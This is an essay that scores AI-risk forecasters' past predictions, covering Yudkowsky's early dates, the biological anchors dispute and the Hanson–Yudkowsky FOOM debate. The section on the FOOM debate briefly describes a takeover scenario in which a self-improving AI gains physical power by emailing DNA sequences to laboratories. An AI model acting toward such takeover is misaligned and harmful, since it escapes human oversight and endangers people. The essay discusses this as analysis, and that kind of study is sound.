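# How well pessimistic AI-risk forecasters have predicted AI progress

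## The forecasters, their main claims and how forecasts are scored

Some people who think advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe have also spent years predicting how soon AI would match human ability, whether it would get there in jumps or along steady trends, and what would drive its progress. The oldest of these predictions date from the 1990s, and a fair number can now be checked. Readers who cannot judge the technical arguments often rely on these predictions instead, reasoning that someone who foresaw how AI would develop is worth listening to about its consequences.

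In this debate, a *pessimist* is a forecaster who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Pessimists can expect AI progress to be slow or fast, and the best-known ones expect it to be fast. *Gradualists* expect AI capability and its economic effects to grow fairly smoothly, though possibly very fast. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Much of the disagreement is about how long takeoff will last and how much warning will come before it.

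### The forecasters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the longest record of the group. He expected a fast, local takeoff, which he named *FOOM*, with one AI or project outrunning everyone else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which the takeoff lasts weeks or hours and leaves the AI able to quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. Recursive self-improvement would drive this takeoff, as AI improved AI and each gain made the next one easier or faster.

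Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, shares most of this outlook and has made few public forecasts of his own. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the two divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. They consider the date a hard call and decline to predict it. They give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first would be ready in six years.

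Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, by contrast wrote scenarios with specific dates, *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021 and, with co-authors, *AI 2027* in 2025. He expected language models to keep improving as developers scaled them up with more computing power, data and parameters but largely the same method, and then to improve much faster once AI took over AI research.

On the gradualist side, the economist Robin Hanson argued against FOOM in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. He stressed computing power and accumulated content as the drivers of progress, and he thought emulations of human brains would probably arrive before human-level AI written from scratch. The book version of the debate also contains a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

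Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the gradualist case in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still put about a one-in-three chance on a fast takeoff, so he is a gradualist only relative to Yudkowsky. Even his "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents, gives his definition as world output completing a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times any recent rate of world economic growth.

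Most of the pessimist forecasts that can be scored come from Yudkowsky, and Kokotajlo's two scenarios are the main addition. A verdict on "the pessimists" is therefore largely a verdict on Yudkowsky's judgment, not on that of everyone who fears AI.

How fast AI will progress and whether it will end in catastrophe are largely separate questions. A forecaster could be badly wrong about dates and right about catastrophe, or the reverse. Christiano agrees with much of what Yudkowsky says about the urgency of the problem but rejects his account of takeoff. The two questions are connected in one way. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, noted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that the early arguments for catastrophe often depended on the premise of a very sudden takeoff. If that premise is false, those arguments fail, though others may still hold.

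### Pace, continuity and character

A forecast about AI can concern pace, continuity or character. *Pace* is how fast capability grows, or the year by which a system does some particular thing. *Continuity* is whether a measure stays on its earlier trend or jumps well above it. *Character* is what drives progress (a new insight, or more computing power and data) and who leads it (one small team, or a crowded industry). People often confuse these. Someone who predicted in 2010 that a few programmers with a brilliant idea would build human-level AI by 2035 could turn out roughly right about the year but wrong about how it happened and who did it.

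Forecasts about continuity are hard to test because both sides expect many trends to stay smooth in the near term. In the gradualist picture, as *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes it, the world already looks strange before human-level AI arrives, after several years of wild economic growth. In the opposing picture, AI goes from relatively unimpressive to strongly superhuman in perhaps a few hours, and the world can look quite ordinary until then. Yudkowsky has described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end, and has said that both he and Christiano will extrapolate straight lines over the near term while there are lines to extrapolate. Years of smooth progress are therefore weaker evidence against him than they might seem. Christiano replied that a gradualist should give any particular trend a higher chance of staying smooth than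 Yudkowsky does, and that this should yield plenty of disagreements to bet on now, even if the difference on each question is modest.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if its terms of *resolution* are set before the event. These terms specify what counts as the event happening, by what date, and who decides. "AI will be good at mathematics by 2030" is too vague because it doesn't define "good" or specify who decides. A version that can be scored is "An AI system will answer at least 90% of the questions on a named exam by 31 December 2030, according to the exam's publisher." The forecaster then states a probability $p$ that the event will happen, and after the deadline the question resolves as true or false.

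The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, the score is measured in bits. A perfect score is zero and all others are negative, so higher is better.

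Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the score is lowest, and therefore best, at $p = q$. The same holds for the logarithmic score. The rules differ near certainty. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.98, which is only a little worse. Their logarithmic scores are −3.3 and −6.6, and a forecast of 0% gets minus infinity. The choice of rule therefore matters for these forecasters, who tend to speak with great confidence.

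Now take an invented case. One forecaster gives an event 30%, another gives it 60%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log score, event happens | Brier, no event | Log score, no event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.74 | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.74 | 0.36 | −1.32 |

The event happens, so the second forecaster scores better under both rules, by exactly one bit under the logarithmic rule. The likelihood ratio for the same comparison is the probability the second forecaster gave the outcome divided by the probability the first gave it, or 0.60/0.30 = 2. A reader who started at even odds on which forecaster had the better model should now favor the second by two to one, a probability of about 67%. A *bit of credit* is the gain from giving the outcome twice the probability that one's rival gave it. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.70/0.40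 = 1.75 in favor of the first forecaster, or about 0.8 bits.

A single question provides little evidence about which forecaster is better. Even if 60% is exactly the right probability, the better forecaster will score worse four times in ten, and their average advantage is 0.28 bits per question. A reader would need about a dozen independent questions like this to reach ten-to-one odds in that forecaster's favor.

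### What goes wrong with scores made afterwards

Hardly any of the older predictions about AI came with probabilities or resolution terms, so people have had to grade them in hindsight, which leads to generous grades. Vague wording causes much of the problem. One admirer recalled in 2022 that Yudkowsky had said, at a party in March 2005, that a program beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind). AlphaGo did beat a champion eleven years later, but there is no factual test for "a sign of real progress", and nobody wrote the remark down at the time. A forecaster who writes as Jotto observed in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that many people think AGI needs no careful definition because its arrival would be obvious. Yet even the AGI question on Metaculus,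 a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, had ambiguities serious enough to threaten its resolution.

A missing baseline is harder to notice. If every informed person would have given an event a 90% chance, a forecaster who also gave it 90% has a likelihood ratio of 1 and deserves no extra credit, however impressive the prediction looks ten years later. Forecasts therefore need to be compared with a rival's forecasts or a substitute, such as the crowd's median or a simple extrapolation of the trend. Christiano pressed this point with Yudkowsky in 2021, arguing that if they both expected the same next five years, neither could claim afterwards that events had supported his view over the other's.

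Selective examples can also hide differences in accuracy. Suppose two forecasters each made fifty checkable predictions, and one got forty right while the other got twenty-five. A reader could pick six bad misses or six striking hits from either record, depending on whether they were hostile or friendly. Six examples of one kind are almost no help in telling the two forecasters apart.

Garfinkel's post collected errors and seemingly overconfident claims from Yudkowsky's career under a heading that called them cherry-picked, and said that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky's record look better. A reader of his link-post on LessWrong asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading. Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a bad impression, and taken the examples that first came to mind. He had wanted to present them as the beliefs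 that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's work, then realized that he could not defend this and that the sample was very plausibly biased. He called it a significant oversight not to have said so at the start.

He stood by the conclusion. He answered the objection that anyone's youth would supply such a list by saying that most young people do not found an organization and spend years on it because of a forecast of near-term extinction. That seems right to me as far as it goes, since a prediction someone spent years acting on is better evidence of how they think than a passing remark.

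It cannot supply a rate of error, though, and neither can the lists of hits that admirers compile.

### The 2022 dispute over track records

The sharpest argument on the subject began over claims of success made only after the event. Jotto compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing, says nobody can time a recession, and takes credit at every selloff. In Jotto's view, a real forecasting record needs forecasts that are registered in advance, have numbers attached, are clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, and are numerous enough to rule out luck.

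The evidence was a handful of remarks. Yudkowsky had claimed that, judging by later events, he did better than Hanson in the FOOM debate. In the spring of 2022, when the Metaculus estimate for an early form of AGI moved several years closer, he also mocked its forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions". The criticism has a serious basis, because forecasters who can foresee the direction of their next revision should make it now. But Yudkowsky had not posted a distribution of his own for comparison. He had explained elsewhere that he considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He conceded, though, that his behavior implied a median well before 2050. Jotto answered that practice improves stated probabilities, and that nobody can know whether an intuition is any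 good without testing it.

Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto changed "claimed" to "implied". Yudkowsky replied that his first jibe had implicitly predicted another large revision within three years, that such a revision came a month later, and that this was a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". One commenter put 80% on a five-year drop in the Metaculus median for general AI at some point in the following three years. Against that baseline, even a completely certain prediction of the drop would score a ratio of only 1/0.8 = 1.25, or about a third of a bit.

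Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made a better objection. He argued that if only numerical forecasts count, Yudkowsky has no track record rather than a bad one, and his critics cannot use Garfinkel's equally informal list of misses against him. He is right that consistency requires this. The same standard also leaves very few people in the field with any track record, as a later reviewer of Jotto's post pointed out.

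In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defended Yudkowsky by arguing that pioneers deserve a different standard. He said that opening up a new field is nothing like forecasting the weather or next year's events, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry". In his view, people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made a big claim. Ngo granted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that the main use of such a thinker is to show which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter less.

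Garfinkel replied that whether someone is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether others should adopt his probabilities, and that it matters a lot whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. He added that one way to be early is simply to be too confident. Garfinkel has the stronger argument here, because Ngo's is a good reason to read Yudkowsky but a weak reason to adopt his probabilities. Jotto had also answered a related excuse, that short-range questions cannot reveal long-range judgment, by arguing that perhaps nobody can forecast thirty years ahead, but someone who is well calibrated over three years surely has a better chance.

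By then Yudkowsky did have one numerical disagreement with Christiano on record. He gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would score exactly one bit better than Christiano. Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise.

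## Dates given for human-level AI, from 1996 to the dispute over biological anchors

Yudkowsky later refused to name years, but between the ages of seventeen and twenty-two he named several in emails, mailing-list posts and essays. All those years have passed. He was usually predicting a *Singularity*, which he defined in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

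### The early dates

The earliest forecast that comes with its arithmetic is in an email of 28 November 1996, headed *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*. Yudkowsky took the human brain to perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and the computers of the day 10<sup>12</sup>, so computers had to become 100,000 times faster. With one doubling every eighteen months, that takes

$$\log_2(10^5) \times 1.5 \approx 16.6 \times 1.5 \approx 25 \text{ years},$$

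which leads to about 2021. After that, the computers would do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling would still take eighteen months, but the researchers would then be thinking twice as fast and would finish the next one in nine months, and the one after in four and a half. The series 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … adds up to three years, at which point computing power "goes to infinity". Hence his date for the Singularity, approximately 2025. He added that the arguments were "actually totally implausible", too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

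People more often quote Yudkowsky as predicting 2021. That year comes from *Staring Into The Singularity*, an essay he announced ten days before the email. The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* quotes a version of the essay with a doubling time of two years and a Singularity in 2021. But he kept revising the essay, and version 1.2.5 is dated 27 May 2001, so the 2021 prediction may be later than 1996.

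In 1999 Yudkowsky turned to nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He reported that Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous, was now saying 2013, and gave his own guess as "no later than 2010", in a passage quoted in Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought the technology was powerful enough to destroy the planet and would almost certainly be misused deliberately, so AI had to come first. *The Plan to Singularity* sets 2010 as the target for a *seed AI*, a program able to redesign itself to become more intelligent, and calls 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky described the target there as a deadline and "not the most likely date", so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast. He also thought the job would take a whole industry, because a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget.

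By January 2001 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about that. Jim Fehlinger, a member of a mailing list, had noticed that the expected date kept getting closer, from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was so "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date that Fehlinger could rely on that date. The main reason he gave was that he had figured out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

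He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, and he argued that the brain needs its huge number of cells mostly to make up for this slowness, while a fast chip could do the same work one step at a time. By the arithmetic of 1996, a cut of that size brings the date forward by fifteen to twenty years, enough by itself to move it from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. His last reason was that he had stopped thinking about the distant date as a curiosity and started asking when he needed to act to be in time. This makes it harder to tell how much 2008 was a forecast and how much it was a deadline.

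Two later statements are plainly forecasts. Garfinkel quotes the first, from 2001, about the AI that Yudkowsky's own small team would build. The second is in *Re: When Singularity?*, a mailing-list post from January 2002.

| Written | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1996 | Singularity in about 2025 | Missed |
| Between 1996 and 2001 | Singularity in 2021 | Missed |
| 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Missed |
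| 2001 | His team's AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| January 2002 | Singularity between 2005 and 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Missed |

Some of these misses are worse than others. If AI far beyond human ability arrives in the next few years, the 1996 email will have been off by only a little, and it relied only on a hardware trend and a guess about the brain. The forecasts that relied on his own insight into how to build a mind did much worse. The assurance about 2025 was the worst. If "rely on it" meant a probability of 95%, a rival who gave a Singularity by 2025 a probability of 5% would have outscored him by more than four bits on that question alone.

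### What the early errors say about him

Garfinkel considered the nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 forecast the two fairly clear-cut items on his list. He thought they showed Yudkowsky's habit of holding dramatic views with too much confidence, and concluded that people should not defer to him on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. As further evidence, he cited the documentation for Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky's institute sponsored in 2001. The foreword promised that Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

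Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen unfavorable examples and had not properly read some of the technical documents he mentioned. He put the chance that he would later want to correct something in the post at about 50%. He also said it might be unfair to bring up the nanotechnology essay, since Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last updated it. He kept it because he thought it closely resembled Yudkowsky's present view, which is again a very high and unusual confidence that a coming technology will soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky had also thought about nanotechnology a great deal by then, and Garfinkel did not consider twenty all that young.

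Yudkowsky has publicly disavowed all his work from before 2003, including every forecast in the table, which is an obvious objection to counting those forecasts against him. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky's account of his early mistakes is about why he took so long to see that a superhuman AI might be dangerous. On Garfinkel's reading, Yudkowsky regretted planning to build an AI without making sure it would be safe, but did not discuss having been far too sure that he could build one. The disavowal also does not cover a 2005 post in which he was still recruiting for such a project and wrote that his latest theory of AI might let it get by with fewer people, provided they were brilliant.

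Critics also called Garfinkel's sample one-sided. They had a point about the post as a whole, but the complaint is weaker for dates. Yudkowsky's posts of 1996, January 2001 and January 2002 all err in the same direction as Garfinkel's two examples, and his predicted dates got earlier over time. The record doesn't show whether he would have kept making this error, because he soon stopped giving dates.

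### Declining to name a year

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued about how long takeoff would last and treated the decade in which it would start as unknown. His fullest defense of this position was an October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that besides warning people of a fire, an alarm lets them leave the building without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which students usually reported smoke coming into the room when they were alone, but usually did not when they sat with two impassive actors. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but no fire alarm, meaning no result after which researchers would generally agree that AGI was close.

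Yudkowsky's historical examples were people who misjudged their own inventions. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if the people doing the work can be that wrong, an expert's feeling that AGI is decades away is weak evidence. He added that this did not show AGI to be near.

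He had said something similar before. The post *Will AGI surprise the world?* quotes him rejecting the idea that everyone will take the problem seriously once AI becomes more sophisticated. He suggested that the public would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and earlier news stories such as Deep Blue's victory at chess. That prediction has held up poorly, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed public discussion of AI in a way that no chess program had.

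Yudkowsky and Soares held to this refusal in 2025, which protects them from the kind of miss in the table above.

The claim that nobody can time AGI could still be undermined if a repeatable method kept predicting the dates of earlier milestones correctly. One correct guess about AGI itself would not be enough, because so many people are guessing that somebody will be right by luck. The fire-alarm argument is easier to disprove. It would be false if researchers broadly agreed that AGI was near and it then arrived several years later, on schedule. Researchers still disagree, as Yudkowsky expected, though a gradualist could have expected that too.

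Forecasters who refuse to name a year usually still reveal something about their timelines. Yudkowsky has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether the world will end by 2030, and anyone who says that little time is left has disclosed part of a probability distribution. But the forecast can't be scored without the rest of the distribution. Yudkowsky came closest to giving a full one when he attacked somebody else's date.

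### The biological anchors estimate

That date came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds much of the work on AI risk. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated when someone would first build *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, explains the method. Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain does. She then estimated how much it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a neural network that does the same amount, and reduced that figure year by year to allow for better algorithms. Finally, she projected the price of computing and how much companies would be willing to spend, and looked for the year in which someone could afford the training run.

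The second step is the most speculative. For it, she took a weighted average of several guesses, called "anchors". Some started from the size of the brain and varied the length of task that the AI had to learn to plan for, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, most of it by nematode worms. The median forecast was the early 2050s. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a plain-language account of the method, called it the best available way to get a best guess. Someone with inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy later recalled, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that a median of about thirty years fairly summarized what the organization believed around 2020.

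In December 2021 Yudkowsky replied with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, written largely as imaginary dialogues. In the first, he confronts the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used a similar calculation in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of cognition and algorithms improves, and how much computing power AGI would need at any given level of that knowledge. He argues that the first can be read off a graph but nobody knows the second or the third, and that ignorance of either is enough to make the predicted date worthless.

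Yudkowsky was attacking a kind of calculation he had made himself in his 1996 email, using one anchor and making no allowance for better algorithms.

He added that the date was probably too late. The field had changed its basic approach several times, from hand-written logical rules to tree search to deep learning, and he saw no reason to expect it to spend thirty years only scaling up the latest one. If deep learning would not produce human-level AI until the 2050s, he thought people would probably find a better approach before then. His concession about a median well before 2050 comes from this essay.

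Defenders of Cotra's report said Yudkowsky had misread it. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* points out that Cotra did not assume deep learning would be the route, and quotes her view that the estimate could be a useful median even if transformative AI came about in a very different way. This does not fully answer Yudkowsky, because if there are several routes, AI arrives by the fastest, and the date for any one route is the latest it could arrive. To treat that date as a median, Cotra needed reasons for delay that roughly balanced the chance of a shortcut, and Yudkowsky thought the shortcuts mattered more.

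### Which inputs failed

Alexander reviewed the dispute in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He wrote that the dates under discussion by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s (Kokotajlo's scenarios are at the early end), and that a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022. Yet most of her premises had held up. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centers, and her forecasts of their spending and the price of computing were close.

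To find the error, Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the growth rates in both versions with data from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. The important quantity is *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it.

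| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8× (implied by the other two) | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

About three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, is in the algorithms. A simplified version shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, to the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the time needed is

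$$t = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g},$$

or about 22 years for $g = 3.6$ and about 12 years for $g = 10.7$. Cotra's own model gives later dates than this because it lets growth slow down, since spending on AI cannot outrun the economy forever. When Crox put Epoch's rates into Davidson's model, the date came out as 2030.

Cotra had taken her figure for algorithms mainly from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, reasoning that researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but not on a transformative AI that did not exist yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made most of the gains,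 and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the paper implied that efficiency grew by a factor of only about 1.7 a year.

She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted that admission at the time, although his main complaint was about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later criticized the model for a related fault, using single values for some of its main inputs instead of ranges. That made the result look more certain than it was. The report gave a less than 10% probability that AI would arrive as early as the median forecast of 2026.

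Some critics suspect that the inputs hardly mattered. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, wrote that any bureaucracy can get a sincere person to produce 169 pages with an unshocking conclusion. The history of the algorithm figure is some evidence against this. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, and the halving times she had from it, 13 to 36 months, were also far too long.

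David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific objection in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are very weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. This is Yudkowsky's third unknown, and his criticism seems to have been right on this point. Alexander defends the model by arguing that the anchors matter less than they appear to, because the extreme ones cancel out and the model gives nearly the same date with only the most plausible one left in. He concedes that this may have been luck.

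The two sides also disagree about whether the change of approach that Yudkowsky expected has happened. Alexander thinks it has not, and counts one relevant break in the trends since 2020, which was the arrival in 2024 of *test-time compute* (letting a model do more computation while it works on an answer). *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts this as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4 with at most about ten times the training compute, while earlier generations had each needed about a hundred times more. The same post concedes that the shift does not feel as large as the one that produced today's language models. A commenter there added that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander has the better case, since Crox's version of the model reaches 2030 from measured growth rates without including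 a new approach.

So far, then, Yudkowsky has been right about the direction, but for a reason other than the one he stressed. Alexander gives him credit because he argued that AI would arrive early if either deep learning paid off quickly or something replaced it, and the first possibility now looks correct. The reply goes further and says simply that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. But neither forecast has resolved. Alexander is comparing a forecast from 2020 with forecasts from 2026, which could also be wrong.

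If AGI arrives by the early 2030s, a forecaster who had given that a 50% chance would outscore Cotra by more than two bits. Yudkowsky published no such probability, and "well before 2050" is as consistent with 2025 as with 2040. He had also been predicting early dates for AI since 1996, and a forecaster who always does so will look right whenever the prevailing estimate is too late.

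## Insight or computing power: the predictions in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

By the time Yudkowsky debated Hanson in 2008, he had already rejected the kind of arithmetic he had used in his 1996 email, on much the same grounds that he later used against Cotra's biological anchors. He made only qualitative predictions in the debate. When Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers.

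*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts and later material. It contains few probabilities, but it makes definite claims about how people would build AI, and readers can now compare many of them with what happened.

### Two pictures of how AI would arrive

Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario he tended to imagine. In this scenario, a programming team much like the AGI projects of the day combines a few deep insights of its own with published ones. It works in its basement for a while and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI then absorbs what it needs from the Internet. Yudkowsky suggested it might gain physical power by working out how proteins fold and emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that send back finished proteins within 72 hours.

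Yudkowsky's reasons came largely from biology. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost the same parts, yet chimpanzees do no science, so he thought a small change in design must have made an enormous difference. The human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, and he believed most of it was junk, which suggested to him that the brain's design could not be very complicated. Neurons are also slow compared with his laptop, which ran at two billion cycles a second, so he thought a computer with the right program might think a million times faster than a person.

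Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's team looked as well placed as any small group to improve itself past the rest of the world, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought minds were like cities. Someone could lay out a better New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because most of a city's value comes from the people already in it and what they do.

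Hanson expected rapid change, but he thought the whole economy would speed up together as firms traded and copied improvements. He saw history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. If that pattern held, the next mode would double the world economy every week to every month, though he thought there was a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would fail. He put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

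Neither man's view can be scored as a whole, because takeoff has not happened. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author 1a3orn picked claims that could be checked against the fifteen years after the debate. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict in 2023 |
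| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a hand-built store of facts a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a modest margin | Yudkowsky, but weak evidence |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Very little | Yes | Hanson |
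| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and stored knowledge | Hanson |
| How many insights are still missing? | About ten | Very many, mostly small | Hard to call, leaning to Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Not much, with the right design | Yes, a great deal | Too unclear to call |

### Cyc and brain emulation

Cyc, the hand-built store of facts, was a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Its staff entered common-sense knowledge as logical statements, such as that Bob works as an engineer, and a program drew conclusions from them. Lenat believed that computers learned slowly because they knew so little, and that people therefore had to type in knowledge until the system could read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible and wrote that if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would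 import Cyc's knowledge.

Yudkowsky called almost all of that knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a random symbol and seeing what the system could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would be left with little more than counting and some simple logic. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, and that conversation is a real ability.

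Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Its owners still had customers in 2023 and claimed 25 million logical statements, but the companies that built the leading language models did not need those statements. Hanson had conceded by 2011 that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. Yudkowsky's test now looks weaker than his conclusion, though. A language model receives words and pieces of words as arbitrary numbers and learns how to use them from patterns in an enormous amount of text, so swapping the labels before training would make little difference. Cyc's symbols had too few connections to one another, and people had to write each connection by hand.

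Hanson estimated that emulation, or copying a human brain into a computer, would take two to six decades, which means between about 2028 and 2068. That forecast has not failed yet, but his comparison with AI was wrong, because he had accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades away. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Yudkowsky deserves only some credit for this, because both men gave very wide ranges for the date and Hanson described their disagreement on this question as modest. Both also contrasted emulation with AI that people would code by hand, which does not describe neural networks well, since they pick up their abilities in training.

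### Whether AIs and AI projects can share

The questions about sharing matter because their answers help determine whether growth would be local. If an AI can easily use what other AIs have learned, a project that works alone misses out on a great deal. If it can't, each project has to rely on its own efforts, and one of them might get far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have difficulty sharing what they learned. He pointed out that nobody in 2008 could buy ready-made learned knowledge and plug it into a new AI system, and that the AGI projects he saw at conferences had nothing in common. He thought even two AIs with the same design would have this difficulty. If both saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He also expected sharing to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, at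 least up to some point that might come only after takeoff.

Hanson answered that, historically, new inventions first appear in a confusing variety of forms (some early cars ran on steam, for example) and then converge on a design that later seems obvious. Once there is a standard, firms compete on small variations and can use each other's work. He thought AI looked so diverse because it was young and because researchers cared more about writing papers than building real systems.

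Designs did converge, and most leading systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. 1a3orn gave several examples of the sharing that followed. Developers routinely reuse a network trained on text or images for another task. They can add image processing to a language model. They can also average the internal numbers of two image generators that began as copies of one model and get a working blend of both.

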